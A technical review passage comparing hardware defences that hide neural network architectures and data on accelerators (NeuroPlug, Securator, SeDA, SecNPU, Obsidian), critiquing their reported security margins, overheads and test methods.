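NeurObfuscator and ObfuNAS rewrite a network before the developer releases it. The rewritten network makes essentially the same accesses on every run, so averaging gives the attacker a precise measurement of the disguised architecture, not the original. Shrivastava and Sarangi use these two tools to illustrate noise with a built-in mean of 22,400. But both tools search for a separate disguise for each network, so an insider has no single constant to leak.

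An attacker can instead learn how such a tool usually changes a network. In *NeuroUnlock*, Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues (2022) generated random networks, disguised them with NeurObfuscator and ran them on an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti. They used a model similar to DeepSniffer to extract the disguised sequence of layers from each trace. They then trained a machine translation model to turn the disguised sequences back into the originals, representing each layer as a word made up of its type and dimensions.

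They also built a disguise of their own, ReDLock, to make the changes harder to learn. For each layer, it decides at random whether to split it, add a layer after it or add a bypass that has no effect. It creates 20 disguised versions of the network and keeps the one that the trace-reading model gets most wrong. The table shows the number of corrections needed per real layer:

| Disguise | Test networks | Before translation | After translation |
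|---|---|---|---|
| NeurObfuscator | Random | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| NeurObfuscator | Well-known | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| ReDLock | Random | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| ReDLock | Well-known | 0.74 | 0.64 |

ReDLock resists the attack much better because its changes follow no pattern. Repetition does not help the attacker because ReDLock makes its random choices only once. However, ReDLock doubled the running time of the well-known networks, while NeurObfuscator increased it by 37 per cent.

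The conditions favoured the attacker. Ahmadi and colleagues assumed that the attacker has the disguising tool, which is reasonable under Kerckhoffs's principle. But they also took their measurements from Nvidia's profiling tool, which requires privileged access, and assumed that the attacker recovers every layer's dimensions correctly.

Undoing the disguise made the stolen architecture useful again. After training, the architecture recovered from a disguised VGG-11 had an accuracy only 1.4 per cent below the original's. The version disguised by NeurObfuscator stayed near 10 per cent, no better than guessing among ten classes.

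Ahmadi and colleagues also used the architectures to design adversarial examples. Examples designed with the disguised architecture succeeded 0.3 per cent of the time, and translation raised this to 75 per cent. But an ordinary public ResNet-34 reached 88 per cent in the same test, so an attacker who wanted adversarial examples did not need to know the architecture.

### How NeuroPlug disguises a layer

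NeuroPlug adds compression to the noise, so the attacker observes

Y = CX + N

where C is the compressed size as a fraction of the original. Even an attacker who removes N learns only the product CX. A feature map of 802,816 bytes compressed to a quarter of its size takes up 200,704 bytes, and so does one of 401,408 bytes compressed to half.

The accelerator arranges the tiles of each layer along a space-filling curve, a single line that passes through the whole three-dimensional block. It takes the tiles at one position from every channel, then moves to the next position in the row, and starts the next row when that one is finished. It reads each feature map once and writes it once in this order, so an attacker can no longer use the number of repeated reads to help infer the layer's dimensions.

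It then compresses the tiles and packs them into bins of 60 kilobytes, as SparseLock does. Unlike SparseLock, NeuroPlug can split a tile between two bins, and it deliberately leaves part of a bin empty. This empty space is the noise N. The accelerator spends the same time on each bin, long enough to process the largest number of tiles a bin may contain.

The noise has a fixed part, α, and a random part that an attacker can remove by averaging. To protect α, *NeuroPlug* makes it a secret of the encrypted model instead of the chip, so a chip designer can't leak it. The model's owner can also replace the secret periodically, but each replacement gives the attacker a new sample of α. If α could be anywhere from 0 to 8,000 bytes with equal probability, the average of 100 different values would typically be within about 230 bytes of the mean. Replacing the secret therefore limits the damage from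 a leak, but doing it often lets an attacker average away α as well.

Repeated weight reads and bypasses in the original traffic are difficult to hide. If neither the input nor the weights fit on the chip, the accelerator has to read the same weights several times, and the number of repetitions shows how large the input is. NeuroPlug can store several copies of the weights one after another so that the repeated reads go to new addresses, but this uses more memory. Bypasses remain visible. Shrivastava and Sarangi accept this as a limitation, though they expect an observer to have difficulty telling which layer a bypass came from.

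### What NeuroPlug costs

In simulations of image classifiers, DNNCloak was 15.48 per cent slower than NeuroPlug. Most of NeuroPlug's speed comes from compression, which alone made the accelerator 2.52 times as fast as the uncompressed baseline. DNNCloak compresses only the weights, whereas NeuroPlug compresses the feature maps too. The comparison therefore does not show that NeuroPlug's disguise adds little delay.

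Shrivastava and Sarangi had reported that SparseLock had an advantage of about 47 per cent over DNNCloak, using the same simulators and accelerator settings. NeuroPlug's smaller advantage suggests that its additional protection cancels much of the speed gained from compression.

NeuroPlug's added circuits and buffers use 130 milliwatts and occupy 1.58 square millimetres. This adds about 29 per cent to the area of the 5.5-square-millimetre accelerator it is based on, though its designers call the overhead modest. Nearly half of the added area is for compression and encryption.

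### Counting the architectures that remain

To estimate how many architectures an attacker would still have to consider, Shrivastava and Sarangi assume that the attacker has removed the varying noise and knows where each layer begins and ends. The true size of a layer is then

X = (Y − α) / C

The attacker does not know α or C, but can guess how likely different values are. For C, the researchers looked at nine well-known image classifiers and found that their data shrank by factors of 1.5 to 40. They combine the two sets of probabilities with the Mellin transform, an integral that turns the distribution of a product into a simple multiplication:

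M(s) = ∫ xˢ⁻¹ f(x) dx, taken from zero to infinity

Here f(x) is the probability density of a quantity. If two quantities are independent, the transform of their product equals the product of their transforms. Reversing the transform gives the probability of each possible layer size.

The attacker tries the possible sizes from most to least likely, so the number of guesses needed is the true size's position in that order. Suppose Y − α is 200,704 bytes, and C is 1/2 with a probability of 50 per cent, 1/4 with 30 per cent and 1/8 with 20 per cent. Dividing Y − α by C gives possible sizes of 401,408, 802,816 and 1,605,632 bytes, in order of likelihood. If the true size is 802,816 bytes, the attacker needs two guesses. The search space for the whole network is the product of the guesses for all its layers, so 13 layers like this one would give 2¹³ = 8,192 combinations.

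For VGG-16, Shrivastava and Sarangi arrive at about 10⁷⁰ combinations. Their introduction says that the factor C makes the search space roughly 10⁷⁰ times as large, but their results do not support this. They give 10⁷⁰ as the total with compression and 10²⁶ as the total with noise alone:

10⁷⁰ / 10²⁶ = 10⁴⁴

Compression therefore adds a factor of about 10⁴⁴. Even 10²⁶ architectures are far too many to train, which suggests that additive noise can work well as long as its fixed part stays secret. NeuroPlug's own total, with compression, is only about 10²⁶ for AlexNet but 10¹⁹⁶ for ResNet-18.

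These totals depend heavily on the assumption that an attacker cannot check one layer at a time. For VGG-16, 10⁷⁰ guesses corresponds to about 240,000 possibilities for each of the 13 convolutional layers. If the attacker could confirm each layer before moving to the next, about three million guesses would be enough, because the guesses would add up instead of multiplying. Shrivastava and Sarangi argue that the only test is to train a complete network and measure its accuracy. But an attacker may not need an exact match, and in the attack on SqueezeNet, short training runs were enough to separate good candidates from bad ones.

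Multiplying also treats the layers as independent, but neighbouring layers have to fit together, and repeated blocks can shorten the list sharply, as they did for SqueezeNet. The effect would be much larger for a transformer, which has dozens of similar blocks. Shrivastava and Sarangi say their design would also work for transformers but report no results for them.

The modelled attacker also makes little use of how people design networks. It considers only sizes divisible by a square larger than one, but about 39 per cent of whole numbers meet that condition. VGG-16's convolutional layers have only five output widths, from 14 to 224, and four channel counts, from 64 to 512. An attacker who guessed that the designer had used only these common values would start with at most 20¹³, or about 8 × 10¹⁶, combinations of feature map sizes before looking at any traffic. That is still too many to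 train, but far fewer than 10⁷⁰.

The amount of noise also matters. When ranking the possible sizes of VGG-16's first layers, Shrivastava and Sarangi let α range up to about 6.4 million, or 43 times the size of the first layer's input. They limited the noise to 8,000 bytes in the speed tests, so it is unclear whether the speed and the search space correspond to the same level of protection.

### What if the attacker can estimate C?

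*NeuroPlug* concedes that its security fails if an attacker can estimate C. Suppose a feature map fills three bins and part of a fourth. If we ignore the noise, its compressed size is between 180 and 240 kilobytes. If compression could have shrunk the data by any factor from 1.5 to 40, the original size could be anything from 270 kilobytes to 9.6 megabytes. Ten of the 20 combinations of width and channels described above fall in that range.

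If the attacker can narrow the factor to between 3 and 5, the range shrinks to between 540 kilobytes and 1.2 megabytes. Only two combinations remain, a map of width 112 with 64 channels and one of width 56 with 256 channels. If every layer left two options, there would be at most 8,192 candidates for the whole network, and many of those would have layers that don't fit together.

C is easiest to estimate in the first layer, because the attacker chose the picture and can compress it themselves. NeuroPlug therefore mixes dummy data into the first layer's tiles. Shrivastava and Sarangi argue that C becomes hard to predict in later layers, since it depends on weights the attacker does not know. They also say that developers can add more dummy data to change C, though this reduces speed.

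This argument is much weaker when a company has built its product on a published network. The attacker can run the published version, compress its feature maps and weights, and calculate how many bins each layer should fill. Leaving 8,000 bytes empty in every 60-kilobyte bin would increase the number of bins by only about 15 per cent, so the attacker might still be able to identify the network from the counts. Shrivastava and Sarangi did not test this attack. Large amounts of secret dummy data could prevent it, but would use up some of the bandwidth that compression saves.

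The earlier SparseLock paper said that the packing needed no added randomness in practice. NeuroPlug does add randomness, yet its total for VGG-16 is more than 10²⁸ times smaller. The two papers count differently, so the newer design is not necessarily weaker, but neither total is a suitable measure of how hard an attack would be.

### Tests so far

Shrivastava and Sarangi tested NeuroPlug against HuffDuff and against the original attack by Hua, Zhang and Suh. For the latter, they calculated the mutual information between the traffic and the hidden dimensions, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Even random data score above zero when the sample is limited. The table combines their results with those for SparseLock:

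| Traffic | Volume | Distance between a write and the next read |
|---|---|---|
| NeurObfuscator | 0.898 | 0.859 |
| DNNCloak | 0.846 | 0.635 |
| SparseLock | 0.749 | 0.331 |
| NeuroPlug | 0.436 | 0.456 |
| Random data | 0.234 | 0.324 |

NeuroPlug hides the volume best, but its score is still almost twice that of random data. SparseLock hides the distance better. These results do not justify the paper's conclusion that NeuroPlug's traffic is statistically very similar to a truly random source.

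NeuroPlug was close to random data when measured by correlation, but a low correlation is weak evidence of security. Suppose a scheme always makes five accesses for one network, but makes either four or six, with equal probability, for another. Both average five, so the correlation between network and traffic is zero, yet an attacker can tell the two apart from a single reading.

Deutsch, Na and colleagues (2023) make the same objection to correlation in *Metior*, a method for measuring how much such schemes leak. They argue that a test should assume an attacker who knows all the probabilities in the scheme and always makes the best guess. They also show that the leak depends on what the scheme has to hide. In one example, a cache with random replacement leaked more about a program that used either one or four cache lines than about one that used either one or two. By the same reasoning,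 two networks of very different sizes should be harder to disguise than two similar ones, so a single figure for VGG-16 is a poor guide to other networks.

Shrivastava and Sarangi also trained the nine best architectures that an attacker could infer from NeuroPlug's traffic. They reached only 10 to 20 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10 per cent. The traces were of little use to this attacker, who could do better without them by training one of the standard networks in the same paper, which reached 81 to 91 per cent.

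No independent team appears to have published an attack on NeuroPlug or repeated its results. In their 2024 review, Potluri and Koushanfar list compression as a separate class of defence, with SparseLock as the only example. The survey by Mohammadi and colleagues still uses the 2018 attack by Hua, Zhang and Suh as its example of attacks on memory access patterns. That attack does not try to estimate C or compare the traffic with a library of published networks, so NeuroPlug's success against it does not test NeuroPlug's main assumption.

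## What the protection costs in speed, bandwidth and chip area

GuardNN had a slowdown of about 5 per cent in simulation, and NeuroPlug's circuits add about 29 per cent to the area of its accelerator. These are different kinds of overhead, and a design can do well on one and badly on another. MACs and version numbers add memory traffic, and encryption engines may be too slow to keep up with the memory. The added circuits take up chip area and use energy, and exchanging security records with the host can delay the computation.

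### Memory traffic for security records

The figure of 12.5 per cent extra traffic for MACs on 64-byte blocks assumes that the accelerator uses every MAC it fetches. If the memory delivers 64 bytes at a time, each fetch brings in eight MACs. An accelerator that keeps all eight makes one extra fetch for every eight blocks of data, but if it keeps only the MAC it needs right away, it makes an extra fetch for every block, which doubles the traffic.

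*TNPU* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022) avoids a hash tree over the whole memory by giving each tile its own version number. It keeps these numbers in a table in the host's secure memory, and a small tree protects only that region. The accelerator's 8-kilobyte cache for MACs helps only a little because a neural network mostly streams through its data. In a simulation published with a rival scheme, the cache missed about 35 per cent of the time, and memory accesses rose by nearly 21 per cent.

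That rival came from Shrivastava and Sarangi, in *Securator*, a design they first posted as *Seculator*. It replaces the table of version numbers with a formula. Suppose that a layer has two input channels and produces three output tiles at each position in the image. The accelerator uses the first channel to compute unfinished versions of all three tiles and writes them with version number 1. It then adds the contribution of the second channel and writes them with version number 2:

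1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2

If the image has four positions, this sequence repeats four times. The accelerator can generate all 24 version numbers from three values: how many times each number repeats (3), the highest number (2) and how many times the whole sequence repeats (4). Shrivastava and Sarangi found that the same kind of formula describes convolutions, matrix multiplications and pooling. The formula fails when the order of accesses depends on the data, so the design does not support dynamic pruning.

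Securator also keeps one running total per layer instead of a MAC for every block in DRAM. It still computes a MAC for each block, but it combines them by exclusive-or in registers on the chip. If A₁ is the MAC of tile A with version number 1, the totals for one position in the example are:

written by this layer = A₁ ⊕ B₁ ⊕ C₁ ⊕ A₂ ⊕ B₂ ⊕ C₂

read back by this layer = A₁ ⊕ B₁ ⊕ C₁

first read by the next layer = A₂ ⊕ B₂ ⊕ C₂

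The two read totals should add up to the written total, and they will not if someone has altered a block. However, the accelerator detects the tampering only after it has read the whole feature map and computed with the altered data.

Xuan and colleagues object that Securator overlooks overlapping tiles and layers that divide the same feature map differently, which can cause repeated checks or false alarms. Their 2026 design, which builds on *SeDA*, chooses blocks that fit both ways of dividing the map. Take two neighbouring tiles that are each 10 columns wide and share two columns. The block width is the greatest common divisor of the parts that do not overlap and the part that does:

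gcd(10 − 2, 10 − 2, 2) = 2

Each tile then consists of exactly five blocks, and the shared columns form a separate block. Smaller blocks normally require more MACs in memory. Both designs avoid this by combining the MACs into totals for a layer, or for all of a model's weights, which are small enough to keep on the chip. A total for the whole model saves the most space, but the accelerator cannot check it until the network has finished running.

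The SeDA simulations covered 13 networks on two accelerators, a large one modelled on Google's TPU-v1 and a small one modelled on the NPU in Samsung's Exynos 990 phone chip. SeDA increased memory traffic by 0.12 per cent on the large accelerator and 0.03 per cent on the small one, and slowed the large one by under 1 per cent. Its reported speed advantage of about 12 per cent matches a comparison with MGX using 64-byte blocks. MGX's designers recommend larger blocks for most networks, and with 512-byte blocks MGX's simulated slowdown was 4.28 per cent on the large accelerator and 2.90 per cent on the small one. SeDA's advantage over that version is about 3 to 4.5 per cent.

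### Encrypting as fast as the memory delivers

An AES engine that processes 16 bytes per clock cycle at 1 gigahertz handles 16 gigabytes a second. A memory that delivers 64 gigabytes a second needs four of them:

64 / (16 × 1) = 4

Slower engines are smaller, but the accelerator needs more of them. Xuan and colleagues list the speed and size of three kinds, from which the totals for a 64-gigabyte memory follow:

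| AES engine | Cycles per 16 bytes | Logic gates per engine | Engines needed at 1 GHz | Total gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipelined | 1 | 78,800 | 4 | 315,200 |
| Parallel | 11 | 9,200 | 44 | 404,800 |
| Serial | 336 | 3,000 | 1,344 | 4,032,000 |

Xuan and colleagues recommend the parallel engine as the best compromise between speed and size, but for this memory the pipelined engine needs fewer gates in total. The parallel engine is the better choice for a slower memory. At 10 gigabytes a second, seven parallel engines need 64,400 gates, while one pipelined engine needs 78,800.

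SeDA and its successor try to avoid the extra engines. One engine computes a single pad for a block of, say, 64 bytes, and the chip derives from it a separate pad for each 16-byte piece. Using the same pad for every piece would be unsafe because feature maps contain many zeros. An all-zero piece encrypts to the pad itself, so an observer could guess that the most common ciphertext in the block is the pad and use it to decrypt the rest.

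SeDA therefore combines the shared pad with AES's round keys, a series of keys that the cipher derives from its main key:

pad for piece i = shared pad ⊕ round key i

This prevents the simple attack but leaves a serious weakness. The address and version number affect only the shared pad, which cancels when an observer combines two pieces of the same block:

pad 1 ⊕ pad 2 = round key 1 ⊕ round key 2

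The difference between the two pads is the same in every block until the main key changes. When both pieces are zeros, the exclusive-or of their ciphertexts equals this difference, so an observer can find it by looking for the most common value across many blocks. The observer can then cancel it in any other block to get the exclusive-or of the two plaintexts, which counter mode is supposed to prevent. In AES-128, the exclusive-or of two consecutive round keys is enough to work out the main key, because each round key follows from the previous one by known, reversible steps.

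The 2026 design uses combinations of round keys, and AES-128 allows 1,024 such combinations. Xuan and colleagues argue that the address and version number break any relationship between the pads, but both still cancel out. The combinations would have to change from block to block to prevent this. SeDA also describes a variant that mixes the address and version number into the key before deriving the round keys. This would remove the constant difference, but SeDA suggests it only for accelerators that need more pads. SeDA's finding that chip area stays almost constant as bandwidth grows therefore does not reliably show how much area secure encryption needs.

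### Chip area and energy

Securator's added circuits occupy 4,210 square micrometres, almost all of it for AES, and use less than a milliwatt. Shrivastava and Sarangi designed them for a 28-nanometre process and scaled the results to 8 nanometres. They list the area of AES-128 once, at 3,900 square micrometres, although the design uses four engines in parallel. If that figure is for one engine, the total is about 15,900 square micrometres (0.016 square millimetres), which is still small.

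The energy needed for encryption grows with traffic. Xuan and colleagues give 165.1 picojoules for the pipelined engine. If this is the energy per 16-byte piece, encrypting 64 gigabytes a second takes:

4 billion pieces × 165.1 picojoules ≈ 0.66 watts

That would matter far more in a battery-powered camera than in a data centre.

Fetching security records also uses DRAM energy. In their simulations, MGX with 64-byte blocks increased memory-access energy by 12.9 to 13.8 per cent, while their own design increased it by less than 1.6 per cent. They report an 87.6 per cent improvement in energy efficiency, which matches the reduction in this overhead from 12.9 to 1.6 per cent. Total memory-access energy falls by only about 10 per cent, from 112.9 to 101.6 per cent of the unprotected level.

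In their 2024 review, Potluri and Koushanfar found that only a few defences quantify their area and power overheads, and that most have very high overheads in performance or area. They recommend keeping both to a small percentage of the original design. Their table mistakenly lists SparseLock's 1.71× speed-up as an overhead, so its figures need to be read with care.

### Waiting for the host

A language model's weights normally pass through the host's memory on their way to a separate accelerator. The host can compute the message authentication codes (MACs) in advance, but the software often rearranges the weights to suit the accelerator. Each MAC depends on the data's address, so the system has to recompute the MACs when the data moves.

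*SecNPU* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that this kind of preparation took 60 to 75 per cent of the time before a model produced its first token. During the rest of the reply, exchanges with the host over security records took about 40 per cent of the time.

SecNPU has a small table on the accelerator that records where each piece of data was in the host's memory. A piece can be as large as a megabyte, so the table needs few entries. When the accelerator checks a block, it looks up the original address so it can use the MAC the host prepared. The accelerator then does the encryption and checking itself, with eight units working in parallel on 512 bytes at a time.

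The design also hides part of the start-up delay. While a language model processes the prompt, its speed depends mainly on computation, which leaves spare memory bandwidth. SecNPU transfers the MACs during this time but doesn't check them until the model starts generating the rest of its reply. The first token can therefore appear before the accelerator has checked the data used to produce it. This could matter in a task such as translating a single word, one of the uses Peng and colleagues had in mind.

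In simulations of a TPU-v1 with 20 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth, running language models with 1.1 to 9 billion parameters, SecNPU took 13.3 per cent more cycles than an unprotected accelerator. A design that relied on the host for all security checks, which is how the SecNPU paper describes TNPU, took 70.9 per cent more, and one that relied on the host only for integrity checks took 38.0 per cent more. SecNPU's circuits add 1.63 per cent to the accelerator's area and 6.6 per cent to its power consumption.

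The first token arrived 1.61 times as fast as with the second of those designs. The reported figures suggest that this start-up has more overhead than Peng and colleagues imply by calling it "near-zero-overhead". If preparation takes 60 to 75 per cent of the start-up time, removing it should make the start 2.5 to 4 times as fast. The separately reported gains from the address table and the postponed checks, 1.14 and 1.33 times, multiply to only 1.52.

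### The same design with very different overheads

Several of these designs have been simulated by more than one team, with results that differ widely:

| Design | Source of the figure | Slowdown against no protection |
|---|---|---|
| TNPU | *Seculator* | 22% |
| TNPU | *Securator* | 27% |
| TNPU | *SecNPU* | 70.9% |
| GuardNN | Its own designers | 5% |
| GuardNN | *Seculator* | 44% |
| GuardNN | *Securator* | 64% or 75% |

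*Seculator* and *Securator* are two versions of the same work. They list the same accelerator settings and use the same five image classifiers in this comparison, but their results differ, and it is unclear why. *Securator* also gives two different figures for GuardNN in different places.

The gap between 5 per cent and the higher figures for GuardNN is easier to explain. Shrivastava and Sarangi gave it a MAC for every 64 bytes and no cache, so each data access needed a separate MAC access. GuardNN's designers used 512-byte blocks. The higher figures therefore show that small blocks without a cache can add a lot of overhead, but they do not describe GuardNN as proposed.

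SecNPU's figure for TNPU comes from a different kind of system. Lee and colleagues studied NPUs inside a larger chip, whereas Peng and colleagues simulated a separate accelerator that reaches the CPU over an external link, which makes requests to the host take much longer. Peng and colleagues also ran language models instead of image classifiers.

"Slower" can refer to lower performance or a longer running time. Shrivastava and Sarangi define performance as the reciprocal of running time, while Peng and colleagues count extra cycles. A design with 75 per cent lower performance takes four times as long to run, but one with a 75 per cent longer running time takes only 1.75 times as long. *Securator* reports a speed 20.56 per cent above TNPU's. If "27 per cent slower" means that TNPU's running time is 27 per cent longer, Securator would take about 5 per cent longer than an unprotected accelerator.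 If it means that TNPU's performance is 27 per cent lower, Securator would take about 14 per cent longer.

Spare memory bandwidth also affects the overhead, as tests of GuardNN with one, two and four memory channels showed. A design with low overhead is of no use to a company if it doesn't protect the secret the company wants to keep. Oblivious memory can increase memory traffic tenfold, but it hides addresses that all the designs in the table leave readable.

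### Scheduling the work around the protection

Better scheduling can recover some of the lost speed without removing the protection. *Obsidian* (Banerjee, Ramrakhyani and colleagues, 2024) studied an accelerator that encrypts and checks its data and uses a shaper like the one in DAGguise to send memory requests at a constant rate.

Suppose the shaper sends 100 requests per millisecond. One layer needs 4 milliseconds of computation but only 100 requests, and the next needs 2 milliseconds of computation and 500 requests. The first layer takes 4 milliseconds, during which the shaper sends 300 dummy requests. The second takes 5 milliseconds because it has to wait for its data.

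If the chip has room for more data, it can fetch some of the second layer's weights early. Replacing 200 of the dummy requests with real ones shortens the second layer to 3 milliseconds:

| | First layer | Second layer | Total time | Dummy requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original schedule | 4 ms | 5 ms | 9 ms | 300 |
| Early fetching | 4 ms | 3 ms | 7 ms | 100 |

An observer sees 100 requests per millisecond either way. The accelerator can fetch weights at any time because they do not change, but it can fetch a feature map only after the previous layer has written it.

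Obsidian first uses a fast mathematical model to choose the tiles, the amount of data each MAC covers and the constant request rate. It then simulates the best schedules in detail and looks for dummy requests to replace. Banerjee and colleagues tested seven networks on a cloud accelerator and a small edge accelerator. The first stage reduced running time by 20.5 per cent in the cloud and 8.4 per cent at the edge. The second stage reduced it by a further 9.1 per cent in the cloud and 12.2 per cent at the edge.

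These savings are relative to a protected accelerator with an unoptimised schedule, so they do not measure the overhead of the protection itself. An unprotected accelerator would also benefit from better tiles. For the first stage at the edge, the abstract reports an energy saving of 19 per cent, but the results section reports 8.4 per cent. Only the lower figure is consistent with the reported total of 21.5 per cent.

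Obsidian sets a rate to suit each network, so the rate and the total running time can still help identify the network. The addresses also remain readable.

### Costs and remaining leaks

Securator+, an extension of Securator, is the only other design here that tries to hide part of the architecture. It pads layers with junk data to disguise their size. Shrivastava and Sarangi enlarged a layer of MobileNet, a small image classifier, up to seven times and found that their design's speed advantage over TNPU grew from 16.6 to 21 per cent. They did not test whether the padding misleads an attacker.

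| Design | Secret protected | Leak left open | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TNPU | Weights, inputs and feature maps | Architecture, through addresses and timing | 22% to 70.9% slower than no protection, in rivals' simulations |
| Securator | Weights, inputs and feature maps | Architecture, through addresses and timing | 20.56% faster than TNPU; 4,210 µm² of added circuits |
| Securator+ | The same, plus the true size of padded layers | Number of layers and their connections | 21% faster than TNPU with a layer enlarged seven times |
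| SeDA | Weights, inputs and feature maps | Architecture; related pads can expose data | Under 1% slower than no protection on the large accelerator |
| SeDA's 2026 successor | Weights, inputs and feature maps | Architecture; related pads, unless the key combinations change | Negligible slowdown; under 1.6% more memory energy |
| SecNPU | Language model weights and users' text | Architecture, through addresses and timing | 13.3% more cycles, 1.63% more area and 6.6% more power |
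| Obsidian | Weights, inputs and changes in the traffic rate | Addresses, total running time and the chosen rate | 29.6% (cloud) or 20.6% (edge) less time than an unoptimised protected accelerator |
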